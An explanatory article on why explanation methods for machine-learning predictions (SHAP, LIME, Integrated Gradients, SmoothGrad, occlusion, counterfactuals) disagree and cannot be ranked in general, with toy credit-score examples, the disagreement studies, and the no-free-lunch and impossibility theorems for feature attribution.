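# Comparing explanation methods for machine-learning predictions: why there is no general ranking by model and data

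## What explanation methods produce and what ranking them would mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. A trained model is a function f, fitted to past examples, that turns an input x (a loan application, a photograph, a sentence) into a prediction f(x), which may be a score, a probability or a label. Some models, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with five terms, are simple enough that a person can understand their predictions by reading the model itself. But deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees compute f(x) through thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and a person who looks at those numbers learns very little about why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

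Post-hoc explanation methods leave the trained model unchanged and use a separate procedure to explain its predictions. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often give different explanations for the same prediction, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose a method. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that it was often unclear when one method is preferable to another. The question is whether a ranking of the methods could settle the choice, either in general or at least for a given kind of model, data and task.

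### One loan refusal, explained three ways

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of a person whom a lender turned down at an annual income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. A toy model that fits their story makes the arithmetic visible. Let a bank give each applicant the score

f(x) = 32 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in the current job

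with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and with any income above £50,000 counting as £50,000. The bank lends at 100 points or more. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has two years in the job, which makes 32 + 60 − 30 + 8 = 70 points, so the bank refuses. (A real credit model would have many more inputs and no formula that anyone could read, which is why the applicant needs an explanation at all.)

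A **feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its part in the prediction. The number has meaning only relative to a baseline, the reference input or distribution that stands for a feature being absent. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the need for a baseline to the way people blame a cause, by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Suppose the baseline is a typical applicant who earns £40,000, owes £8,000, has five years in the job and scores 108. The refused applicant scores 38 points lower, and an attribution can split that gap into −20 for income, −6 for debt and −12 for time in the job. The parts add up to the whole gap, a property called completeness. If the baseline is a group of applicants, the parts of a complete attribution add up to the prediction minus the group's average prediction.

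The bank could choose a different baseline. If it used a reference applicant who also earns £30,000, income would get an attribution of zero. For photographs, a common choice is an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the population average, random draws from the training data and blurred copies of the input among the alternatives.

A **counterfactual explanation** is a changed input, usually close to the original, that gets a different prediction. The obvious one here is "with an income of £45,000 you would have had the loan". Clearing the whole debt would also bring the score to exactly 100, as would raising income to £36,000 and cutting debt to £4,000, or staying another seven and a half years in the same job. Wachter and colleagues call the ideal the "closest possible world" in which the outcome changes, but they leave the measure of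 distance open. They think several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one, because people can change some things and not others. They want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic.

A **surrogate model** is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either near one input (a local surrogate) or everywhere (a global one). Near the refused applicant, the bank's formula without the income cap is a local surrogate that matches the model exactly for incomes up to £50,000. Above that, the two diverge, and at £60,000 the surrogate predicts 130 points where the model gives 110. A local surrogate therefore needs a stated neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs over which it is meant to describe the model. A global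 surrogate might be the rule "refuse anyone who owes more than £9,000 and earns less than £45,000". This rule is short and covers every applicant, but it gets some wrong. It would refuse an applicant with £10,000 of debt, £44,000 of income and ten years in the job, whom the model scores at 130 and approves.

The families partly overlap. The coefficients of a local linear surrogate can serve as a feature attribution. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "surrogate" for both full imitations and partial helper models because the line between them is so hard to draw. Still, one family gives the applicant a list of numbers, another a changed application, and the third a formula or rule, so it is not obvious what it would mean for "−20 points for income" to be better than "earn £45,000".

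### Eight methods that recur

Comparative studies mostly test feature attribution methods against one another, and the same few methods appear repeatedly. In the table, x′ is the baseline and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient, the slope of the prediction as feature i changes.

| Method | What it computes for feature i | What it needs from the model | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input x | Gradients | Signed or absolute values |
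| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ | Gradients | Which value counts as zero |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over n noisy copies of x | Gradients | Noise level σ, sample count n |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient on the straight line from x′ to x | Gradients | Baseline, number of steps |
| SHAP | Average change in the expected prediction when feature i becomes known, over all orders of revealing features | Inputs and outputs; faster versions use internals | Background data, treatment of correlated features |
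| LIME | Coefficient of i in a simple linear model fitted around x | Inputs and outputs | Neighbourhood, number of features kept |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with part i covered) | Inputs and outputs | Size of the patch, what covers it |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), a heatmap built from a network's feature maps Aᵏ | Gradients and feature maps of a convolutional network | Which layer |

The gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each feature. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that multiplying the gradient by the input gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. This makes zero the baseline. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the effect on images: if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The paper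 also found that changing an image by an amount too small for a person to see could sharply change the gradient at a single pixel. To reduce this noise, it proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image. In its trials, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range looked best, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

Integrated Gradients addresses a different weakness, which is that the gradient can be zero for a feature that affected the score. A second applicant earns £60,000, which is above the cap, so a small raise changes nothing and the gradient for income is zero. Yet income has earned this person 20 points more than the typical applicant on £40,000. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from £40,000 to £60,000, which is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of 1 by the income difference of 20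 (in thousands of pounds) gives the missing 20 points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough in practice.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Since each change can depend on which features have already been revealed, SHAP averages the changes over every possible order. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, so Lundberg and Lee offer approximations, some that work for any model and some designed for a particular type.

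Occlusion covers one part of an input at a time and records how the model's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across photographs. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left the ball in view, the classifier's top label changed from the dog's breed to "tennis ball". LIME, as described in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), can cover many parts at once. It greys out random patches of an image or deletes random words from a text, then queries the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with a capped number of terms to the results, giving more weight to copies near the original.

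*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works inside convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition at the time. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds feature maps, small grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part (the ReLU in the table). The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for the VGG network in the paper, which software then stretches over the photograph.

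The type of model and the user's access to it limit which explanation methods can be used. A bank that rents its credit model from a vendor may see only inputs and outputs, so it can use LIME, occlusion and the general form of SHAP, but not methods that need the model's internals. Gradient methods don't work on ensembles of decision trees, even for someone who has the complete code, because the output of these models changes in steps and the gradient is zero at nearly every input. A version of SHAP designed for trees is exact and fast. Methods that work on any model take more computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest with LIME, but about ten minutes for one prediction of a large image network.

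### What people want from an explanation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a person would have pointed at. Sundararajan and colleagues apply their method to a photograph of a butterfly, and it marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. If the network relies on leaves to recognise butterflies, a faithful explanation has to include the leaf, even though marking it looks like an error.

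Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Two applicants whose incomes differ by £10 and who get the same score should presumably be given similar reasons. But stability is easy to achieve with a worthless method. One that always splits the credit equally among all the features, for example, will hardly ever change its explanation.

The remaining criterion is simplicity. Ribeiro and colleagues note that what counts as simple depends on the audience, but that nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even when every weight can be inspected. Simplicity also conflicts with faithfulness, since the only completely faithful description of a complex model may be the model itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue slides,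 cites a scheme with six groups of criteria, which adds localisation, formal axioms and randomisation tests to the criteria described here.

### Five choices inside every comparison

A sentence such as "SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients" leaves out most of what somebody had to decide in order to test it. Smilkov and colleagues did make roughly that claim, and their experiment shows what the short version drops. The full comparison fixes:

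1. the methods and their settings, here SmoothGrad at a certain noise level against Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient;
2. the model, an image network called Inception v3;
3. the data, a random sample of 200 photographs;
4. the task, which was to show a person what the network responded to;
5. the yardstick, "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not the background, as judged by the researchers' own eyes.

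The result may not hold if any of these changes. An example in the same paper hints at this for data. The sign of the gradient carries information for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but discarding it gave clearer explanation images for ordinary photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background.

A small change in how errors are counted can reverse a ranking. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each heatmap and checked it against the true position of the object. When only the network's first guess at the label counted, Grad-CAM had a lower error than its predecessor CAM, 56.5 per cent against 57.2. When any of the top five guesses could count, CAM had the lower error, 45.1 per cent against 46.4. The gaps are small, and CAM ran on a modified version of the network, so this is weak evidence about either method.

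### Three things "better" can mean

The strongest claim is that method A beats method B for every model, dataset, task and evaluation measure. One counterexample refutes it. Mathematical properties come closest to this generality. For example, Integrated Gradients provably satisfies completeness for every model smooth enough to meet the theorem's conditions. Concluding that the method is better also requires assuming that the user needs completeness, and a loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved may not care about it.

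A weaker claim is that A beats B on average over many settings. This can be true even if B often wins, and it depends on the mix of settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that A scores 0.8 on image networks and 0.4 on tree ensembles, while B scores 0.6 and 0.5. With equal numbers of each, A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. With three tree ensembles for every image network, B leads by 0.525 to 0.50. For a bank that uses tree ensembles, B is the better choice in both cases. Averages are still useful, for example to someone who must choose the default method in a software package without knowing who will use it or on which models and data.

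The third kind of claim is a conditional ranking, which holds for a stated type of model, type of data, task and measure of quality. Most practitioners need this kind because they usually have one model, one population of applicants or patients, and one purpose. Recent surveys have also moved towards conditional advice. Innani and colleagues organise theirs around five clinical questions and explicitly avoid naming a universal best method. Sarpong and Commey go further and treat the choice of method as a question of which baseline, notion of absence and kind of alteration match what the user wants to know.

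A conditional ranking can also be too narrow to help. If the order holds only for the model and dataset tested, the next user has to repeat the whole comparison. A useful ranking must specify conditions that a person can check beforehand, such as "tree ensemble, tabular data, applicant wants to know what to change", and must hold for new cases that meet them.

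## Why methods give different answers about the same prediction

Explanation methods can disagree about a prediction even when all of them work as designed. Even a model that multiplies two numbers, f = x₁ × x₂, can show this. For the input (2, 3), the prediction is 6. The baseline, for methods that need one, is (0, 0), where the prediction is 0.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question the numbers answer |
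|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How fast does the output rise per unit of this feature? |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | How much would the output fall if this feature went to zero and the slope stayed as it is now? |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | How much does the output fall if this feature alone goes to zero? |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | How much of the output builds up through this feature as both grow in step from the baseline? |
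| SHAP | 3 | 3 | How much does this feature add, averaged over both orders of revealing the two? |
| Counterfactual with target 4 | −2/3 | −1 | How far must this feature move, with the other one fixed, to bring the output down to 4? |

For f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the prediction is 6. Occlusion gives each feature the whole 6, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero, so its attributions add up to 12, twice the prediction. SHAP avoids this double counting by averaging over both orders in which the features can be revealed. The first feature revealed adds nothing, since the other is still at 0, and the second adds 6, so each gets an average of 3. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature 3. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope for x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 3, averaging 1.5, and x₁ changes by 2, so its attribution is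 1.5 × 2 = 3. SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't agree for every model. For f = x₁² × x₂ at the same input and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4) and SHAP gives (6, 6).

The methods also rank the features differently. The gradient ranks x₁ first, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP give x₁ and x₂ equal importance. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), where the model's output is still 0, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give (1.5, 4.5), which makes x₂ three times as important as x₁. The counterfactual ranks x₁ first if distance is measured in units, because x₁ has to fall by only 2/3 and x₂ by 1. If distance is measured in percentages, the features tie, because each has to fall by one third.

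Each answer is correct for the question in its row. Sarpong and Commey use the same product at the input (1, 1) and call the result "disagreement without error".

### Attribution as local approximation

The rows of the table look like unrelated inventions, and their inventors did have different aims. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods nevertheless solve versions of one problem, which they call local function approximation. Take the input x₀ and make altered copies of it by adding random noise ξ or multiplying by it. The distribution Z of the noise sets the neighbourhood. Then search a family G of simple models for the one that comes closest to f on those copies, with a loss ℓ to measure the distance:

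g* = argmin over g in G of E_{ξ∼Z} [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

In all eight methods, the simple model is linear, g(x) = w·x, and its weights w are the attributions. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. The loss is either squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g, or gradient matching, which compares their slopes with respect to the noise.

| Method | Altered copies of x₀ | Loss |
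|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ + ξ, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ + ξ, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | x₀ + ξ, with Gaussian noise as σ shrinks to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξ × x₀, with one number ξ uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | ξ × x₀, with ξ uniform between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
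| LIME | Each feature kept or set to zero; copies near x₀ weigh more (exponential kernel) | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Each feature kept or set to zero; copies with almost all or almost no features weigh most (Shapley kernel) | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error, fitted to the drop in output |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, and KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

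For SmoothGrad, gradient matching chooses the w with the smallest average squared distance to the gradients at the noisy copies. The mean of a set of points minimizes the average squared distance to them, so the best w is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is the definition of SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, the noise multiplies the input, so by the chain rule each slope with respect to ξ contains a factor of x₀. The best w is then x₀ times the average gradient along the line from zero. In the product example, this gives (2 × 1.5, 3 × 1) = (3, 3), as in the first table.

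LIME can give different answers for the same model and prediction when only the neighbourhood changes. The model gives 6 for the complete copy of (2, 3) and 0 for the other three on/off copies. LIME fits a linear model with an intercept to all four. If the copies have equal weight, it returns (3, 3), like SHAP. If a copy's weight halves with each feature removed, it returns (4, 4). As the weight of the empty copy approaches zero compared with the rest, the answer approaches (6, 6), which is what occlusion gives. A user who accepts the software's default kernel, which sets these weights, may not know that other choices were possible.

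Some local explanation methods evaluate the model far from the input they explain. To explain the prediction at (2, 3), SHAP evaluates the model at (0, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 0), all at least two units away. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) gives an example in which LIME and SHAP assign a feature the same absolute attribution however far the input is from the model's decision boundary, so both describe the model's global behaviour. The paper proposes a version of SHAP with nearby reference points, whose attributions shrink with distance from the boundary. But a small neighbourhood doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In the same example, a linear model fitted locally gave one feature a clearly positive attribution in a region where that feature lowered the output.

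Han and colleagues checked their equivalences on 100 test inputs, comparing seven methods as implemented in a standard software library with the corresponding rows of the framework. Each method's explanations were closest to those from its own row. On continuous data, the methods fell into two groups, with the gradient and SmoothGrad in one, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in the other. These groups differ from the usual classification. For example, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods into perturbation, gradient and linear-approximation techniques, which would put Integrated Gradients with the plain gradient and LIME in a different group.

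### The model-recovery test

The two groups differ mainly in their units. Part of the bank's formula is 2 × income − 3 × debt, and one applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, both in thousands of pounds. The gradient is (2, −3), which is measured in points per thousand pounds. Gradient times input is (60, −30), which is the number of points from the applicant's whole income and whole debt.

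Han and colleagues base a test on this difference. They assume that the complex model f is linear, so a linear surrogate could copy it perfectly. A method passes if some noise distribution of its type makes the surrogate equal to f. Methods with additive noise (SmoothGrad, the gradient and C-LIME) pass and return the weights w. Methods with multiplicative noise return w times x, because one unit of their noise takes a feature from absent to fully present, and the coefficient therefore measures the effect of the feature's whole value. Han and colleagues also tried the methods on a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features in World Health Organization data. SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the model's weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

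The authors present the test as a sanity check on faithfulness and base their advice on it:

- For continuous inputs, such as income, use SmoothGrad, the gradient or C-LIME. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also qualify after a change to the loss, which removes the multiplication by the input.
- For binary inputs, such as whether a word is present, use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because gradients are not defined there.
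- For discrete inputs with more than two values, none of the eight is suitable, and the user should design a new method with discrete noise.

Within each group, the choice comes down to the neighbourhood the user cares about. (Han and colleagues also prove a theorem that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood, and their experiment with altered inputs points the same way.)

A good argument supports the warning about on/off methods for continuous inputs. If f = sin(πx) and x = 1, the model gives 0 whether the feature is present or absent, so a method that tries only these two values can't detect how f varies between them. The case against Integrated Gradients is weaker. For a linear model with a zero baseline, the prediction minus the baseline prediction is the sum of w times x over the features. Completeness requires attributions that add up to that sum, and the bare weights usually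 don't. Integrated Gradients therefore fails the test because it has a property its designers wanted, and the recommended repair removes that property. Somebody needs w to know what another £1,000 of income would do, but w times x to divide up the score. The advice would also lead a bank to use the plain gradient, even though it is zero for incomes above the cap.

Several popular methods do not fit the framework. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) send credit backwards through a network using special rules instead of ordinary derivatives. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different attributions, so the attributions cannot be read as an approximation of the function. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also change the backward pass, and earlier theoretical work found that their output is largely independent of the model. Han and colleagues, citing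 another theoretical paper, put Grad-CAM, its successor Grad-CAM++ and a related method called FullGrad in the same category as Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. Methods that discard the sign of the gradient have a milder problem, which is that they cannot recover a negative weight.

### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies about their use of explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often run into disagreements. They did not mind that the numbers differ, and 24 considered numbers from different methods not comparable. They counted it as disagreement when methods gave a different set of top features (21 people), a different sign for a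 top feature (19), a different order among the top features (18), or a different order between particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16).

The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four use the k features with the largest attributions in absolute value, and two use any set of features the user selects. The last column compares the gradient's (3, 2) with the (1.5, 4.5) that Integrated Gradients gives for baseline (1, 0), with k = 2.

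| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orderings of the selected features | −1 |
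| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features that both explanations put in the same order | 0 |

The same two explanations agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. With k = 1, feature agreement also drops to 0.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The tabular data were COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, labelled by a commercial risk score) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants with 20 features). On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, and used the gradient methods only on the logistic regression and the neural network. They also tested a text classifier for news topics and an image network, ResNet-18. They ran the sampling-based methods until extra samples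 made little difference, so random noise is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so their orderings were closer to opposite than to identical. Feature agreement looked better, but the team compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions.

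On text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the features were segments or pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked on whole segments of a photograph, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels.

The two kinds of units explain much of the pattern in tabular data. Across models, measures and values of k, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The four pairs of gradient methods that consistently disagreed were the four that combine a method returning w with one returning w times x. This explanation does not hold for text, where the gradient methods resembled one another more than they resembled LIME or KernelSHAP, and the gradient and gradient times input shared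 61 per cent of their top words.

A second group of 25 people, about half of them from universities, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation, yet 68 per cent of responses said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants saw a disagreement and had to choose which explanation to rely on, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7 per cent. In 38 per cent of cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons were mostly about reputation or prior belief. A third concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third said that one explanation fitted intuition better, and 23 per cent said that LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data.

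The study is best known for finding that 86 per cent of practitioners either rely on ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements. That figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but the reasons people gave while looking at actual explanations suggest the same thing. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is especially risky because it puts plausibility ahead of faithfulness.

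### The choices behind a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices that are built into an attribution method and that users often don't notice. The product example at (2, 3) shows the effect of most of them.

1. The value function settles what output to use when some features are absent. One option fills the gaps with values from a reference, and another fills them with values that are likely given the features still present.
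2. The reference is the baseline. Moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changed (3, 3) to (1.5, 4.5).
3. The path is the route from the baseline to the input. The straight line gives (3, 3). A route that raises x₁ to 2 first and x₂ to 3 afterwards gives (0, 6), and the reverse order gives (6, 0). All three satisfy completeness.
4. The perturbation distribution is the choice of altered copies and their weights, which moved LIME between (3, 3) and (6, 6).
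5. The conservation rule applies to methods such as LRP and DeepLIFT, and fixes what quantity they pass back through the network. LRP distributes the output itself, while DeepLIFT distributes the difference from the output at a reference input.

For methods that work by removing features, *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) narrows the list to two sources. One is the treatment of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A method can ignore a feature's interactions, divide them among the features involved or count them in full. In the product example, these options give x₁ attributions of 0, 3 and 6. SHAP gives 3 and occlusion gives 6. *GRANITE* proves that if two methods remove features in the same way, any difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of interaction terms, so the methods agree when there are no interactions.

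The second source is dependence between features, which different value functions handle differently. Their toy model includes the terms X₃ + 2X₄, where X₃ is either −1 or 1 and X₄ scatters around X₃ with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose X₄ = 1. A method that fills in X₃ without regard to X₄ gives X₄ an attribution of 2. A method that uses the dependence gives X₄ about 2.76, because X₃ is probably 1 as well. The second attribution is higher because it includes the information X₄ provides about X₃ in addition to X₄'s own term in the formula. A bank faces the same choice between methods when its applicants' incomes and debts rise together.

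GRANITE reduces both kinds of disagreement by dividing the data into regions. The toy model also contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is −1 or 1. Over all the data, the effect of X₁ on its own averages to zero, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Once the data is split by X₂, the two effects are equal, at 3x₁ where X₂ = 1 and −3x₁ where X₂ = −1. However, each region needs its own explanation, so GRANITE is meant to use few regions so that people can still follow the result. It also leaves out methods based on gradients at the input, so it cannot reconcile the gradient with SHAP.

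A single method can also give different answers when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, cites earlier work in which changing only the size of the grey square shifted the highlighted areas of an occlusion map. Two teams that both use occlusion may therefore get less similar explanations than a team using LIME and a team using KernelSHAP on the same image segments.

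Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. By this standard, most of the pairs that Krishna and colleagues compared measured different quantities. Their results show how much explanations can differ, but not that any method was wrong. The disagreement is still a problem in practice because software labels all of these numbers "feature importance" and draws them as the same kind of bar chart.

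The survey proposes three checks, in order, when methods disagree. The first is whether both methods explain the same output (a probability and the raw score behind it are different outputs) and use the same features, since pixels and image segments cannot be compared directly. The second is whether they use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way. The third is to rerun each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the gap is approximation error. Integrated Gradients and SHAP on x₁² × x₂ would pass all three checks and still give (8, 4) and (6, 6), because Integrated Gradients raises both features together while SHAP switches them on one at a time. More computation would not show which division of the credit is better.

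## What has been proved about a best explanation method

Nobody has proved that one explanation method is best. The existing theorems instead show that no method can combine certain properties, or that a user cannot answer certain questions from an attribution alone. How much they rule out depends on their assumptions, and some rule out less than their names suggest.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

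Han and colleagues, who described eight attribution methods as local approximations of a model, also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns a model f, a family G of simple models, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a simple model g is from f at an input x. The distance between f and the whole family is

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(f, g, x)

In words, find each simple model's worst error over all inputs, then take the smallest of these worst errors.

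The distance is easy to compute for the bank's income cap. Let incomes run from zero to £100,000, let G be the linear formulas, and let ℓ be the absolute error in points. The income part of the score rises from 0 to 100 points and stays at 100 from £50,000 upwards. The best straight line is 25 + income (in thousands of pounds), which is 25 points too high at both ends and 25 points too low at the cap, so d(f, G) = 25.

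Now suppose that an explanation g* is accurate to within ε in some neighbourhood of x₀. The theorem is that another neighbourhood exists in which its largest error is at least d(f, G), however small ε is. The proof has three steps:

1. Find the input where g* is most wrong, and call it x_adv.
2. Let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from x₀ to x_adv. It contains x_adv, so the largest error on it is the worst error that g* makes anywhere.
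3. Since g* belongs to G, its worst error cannot be smaller than d(f, G), which is the smallest worst error in the family.

For the refused applicant on £30,000, the local explanation "2 points per £1,000" is exact for incomes up to £50,000. Its error is largest at £100,000, where it gives 200 points for income and the model gives 100. The largest error between £30,000 and £100,000 is therefore 100 points, well above the guaranteed 25.

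The proof needs no assumptions about the type of model or data, but the neighbourhood it constructs may not matter to anyone. An applicant who needs £45,000 to get the loan has no use for a formula that is accurate at £100,000. The theorem also concerns the largest error, so one point with a large error is enough to make a neighbourhood bad. If the model is as simple as the explanation, so that f belongs to G, the distance is zero and the theorem says only that the error is at least zero, which is always true. Without the income cap, for example, the bank's formula would be a perfect explanation of itself in every neighbourhood.

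The no-free-lunch theorem for explanations rules out a simple explanation that matches a complicated model everywhere. It is weaker than its name suggests, because the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in optimisation shows that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, and the theorem for explanations doesn't show that methods are equal in this way. For example, adding 1,000 points to the local formula would make it less accurate at every income, even though both versions would be inaccurate in some neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the user specifies a neighbourhood. After that, the best explanation is whichever one minimises the chosen loss there.

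In their experiment, which methods did best depended on how they altered the inputs. They explained 100 predictions with seven methods, altered the k features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how far the prediction moved. A good method should give its lowest ranks to features that make little difference. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The pattern was the same for the highest-ranked features, and for data on life expectancy and on home-equity loans. Each group did best when the alteration matched what it measures. For a linear model, the first group returns w times x, which is how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to zero, and the second returns w, which is how much it changes per unit of added noise.

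### What a complete attribution leaves unknown

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open whether an explanation can be trusted close to the input it explains. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, take up that case. Their user wants to know what the model does near x, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. They treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature within a distance δ of x, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure the rule:

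- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which the rule does worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst model.

A user who ignores the attribution and rejects at random with probability r has a sensitivity of r and a specificity of 1 − r. To do better than random guessing, a rule must therefore have a specificity greater than 1 − sensitivity.

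The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. There are also two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around x, and the baseline has some probability outside the neighbourhood but within the feature's possible range.
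- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units, a common type, meet this condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

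A model with a single feature shows why. Let x = 0.5, and let the baseline be equally likely to be −1 or 1. Suppose that f(0.5) = 0 and f(−1) = f(1) = −1. By completeness, the attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline, which is 0 − (−1) = 1. This calculation does not use the slope at 0.5. Joining the points in each row of the following table with straight lines gives two models with opposite behaviour near 0.5.

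| x | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | Attribution at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 |
| Falling model | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | 1 |

Any rule the user applies rejects "rising" with some probability r when the attribution is 1. The specificity is then at most 1 − r because of the rising model, and the sensitivity is at most r because of the falling model. Their sum is therefore at most 1, as the theorem states. The general proof constructs such a pair of models for any two local behaviours and any attribution value, by adjusting the slopes outside the neighbourhood until the baseline average has the required value. Linearity extends the argument to many features.

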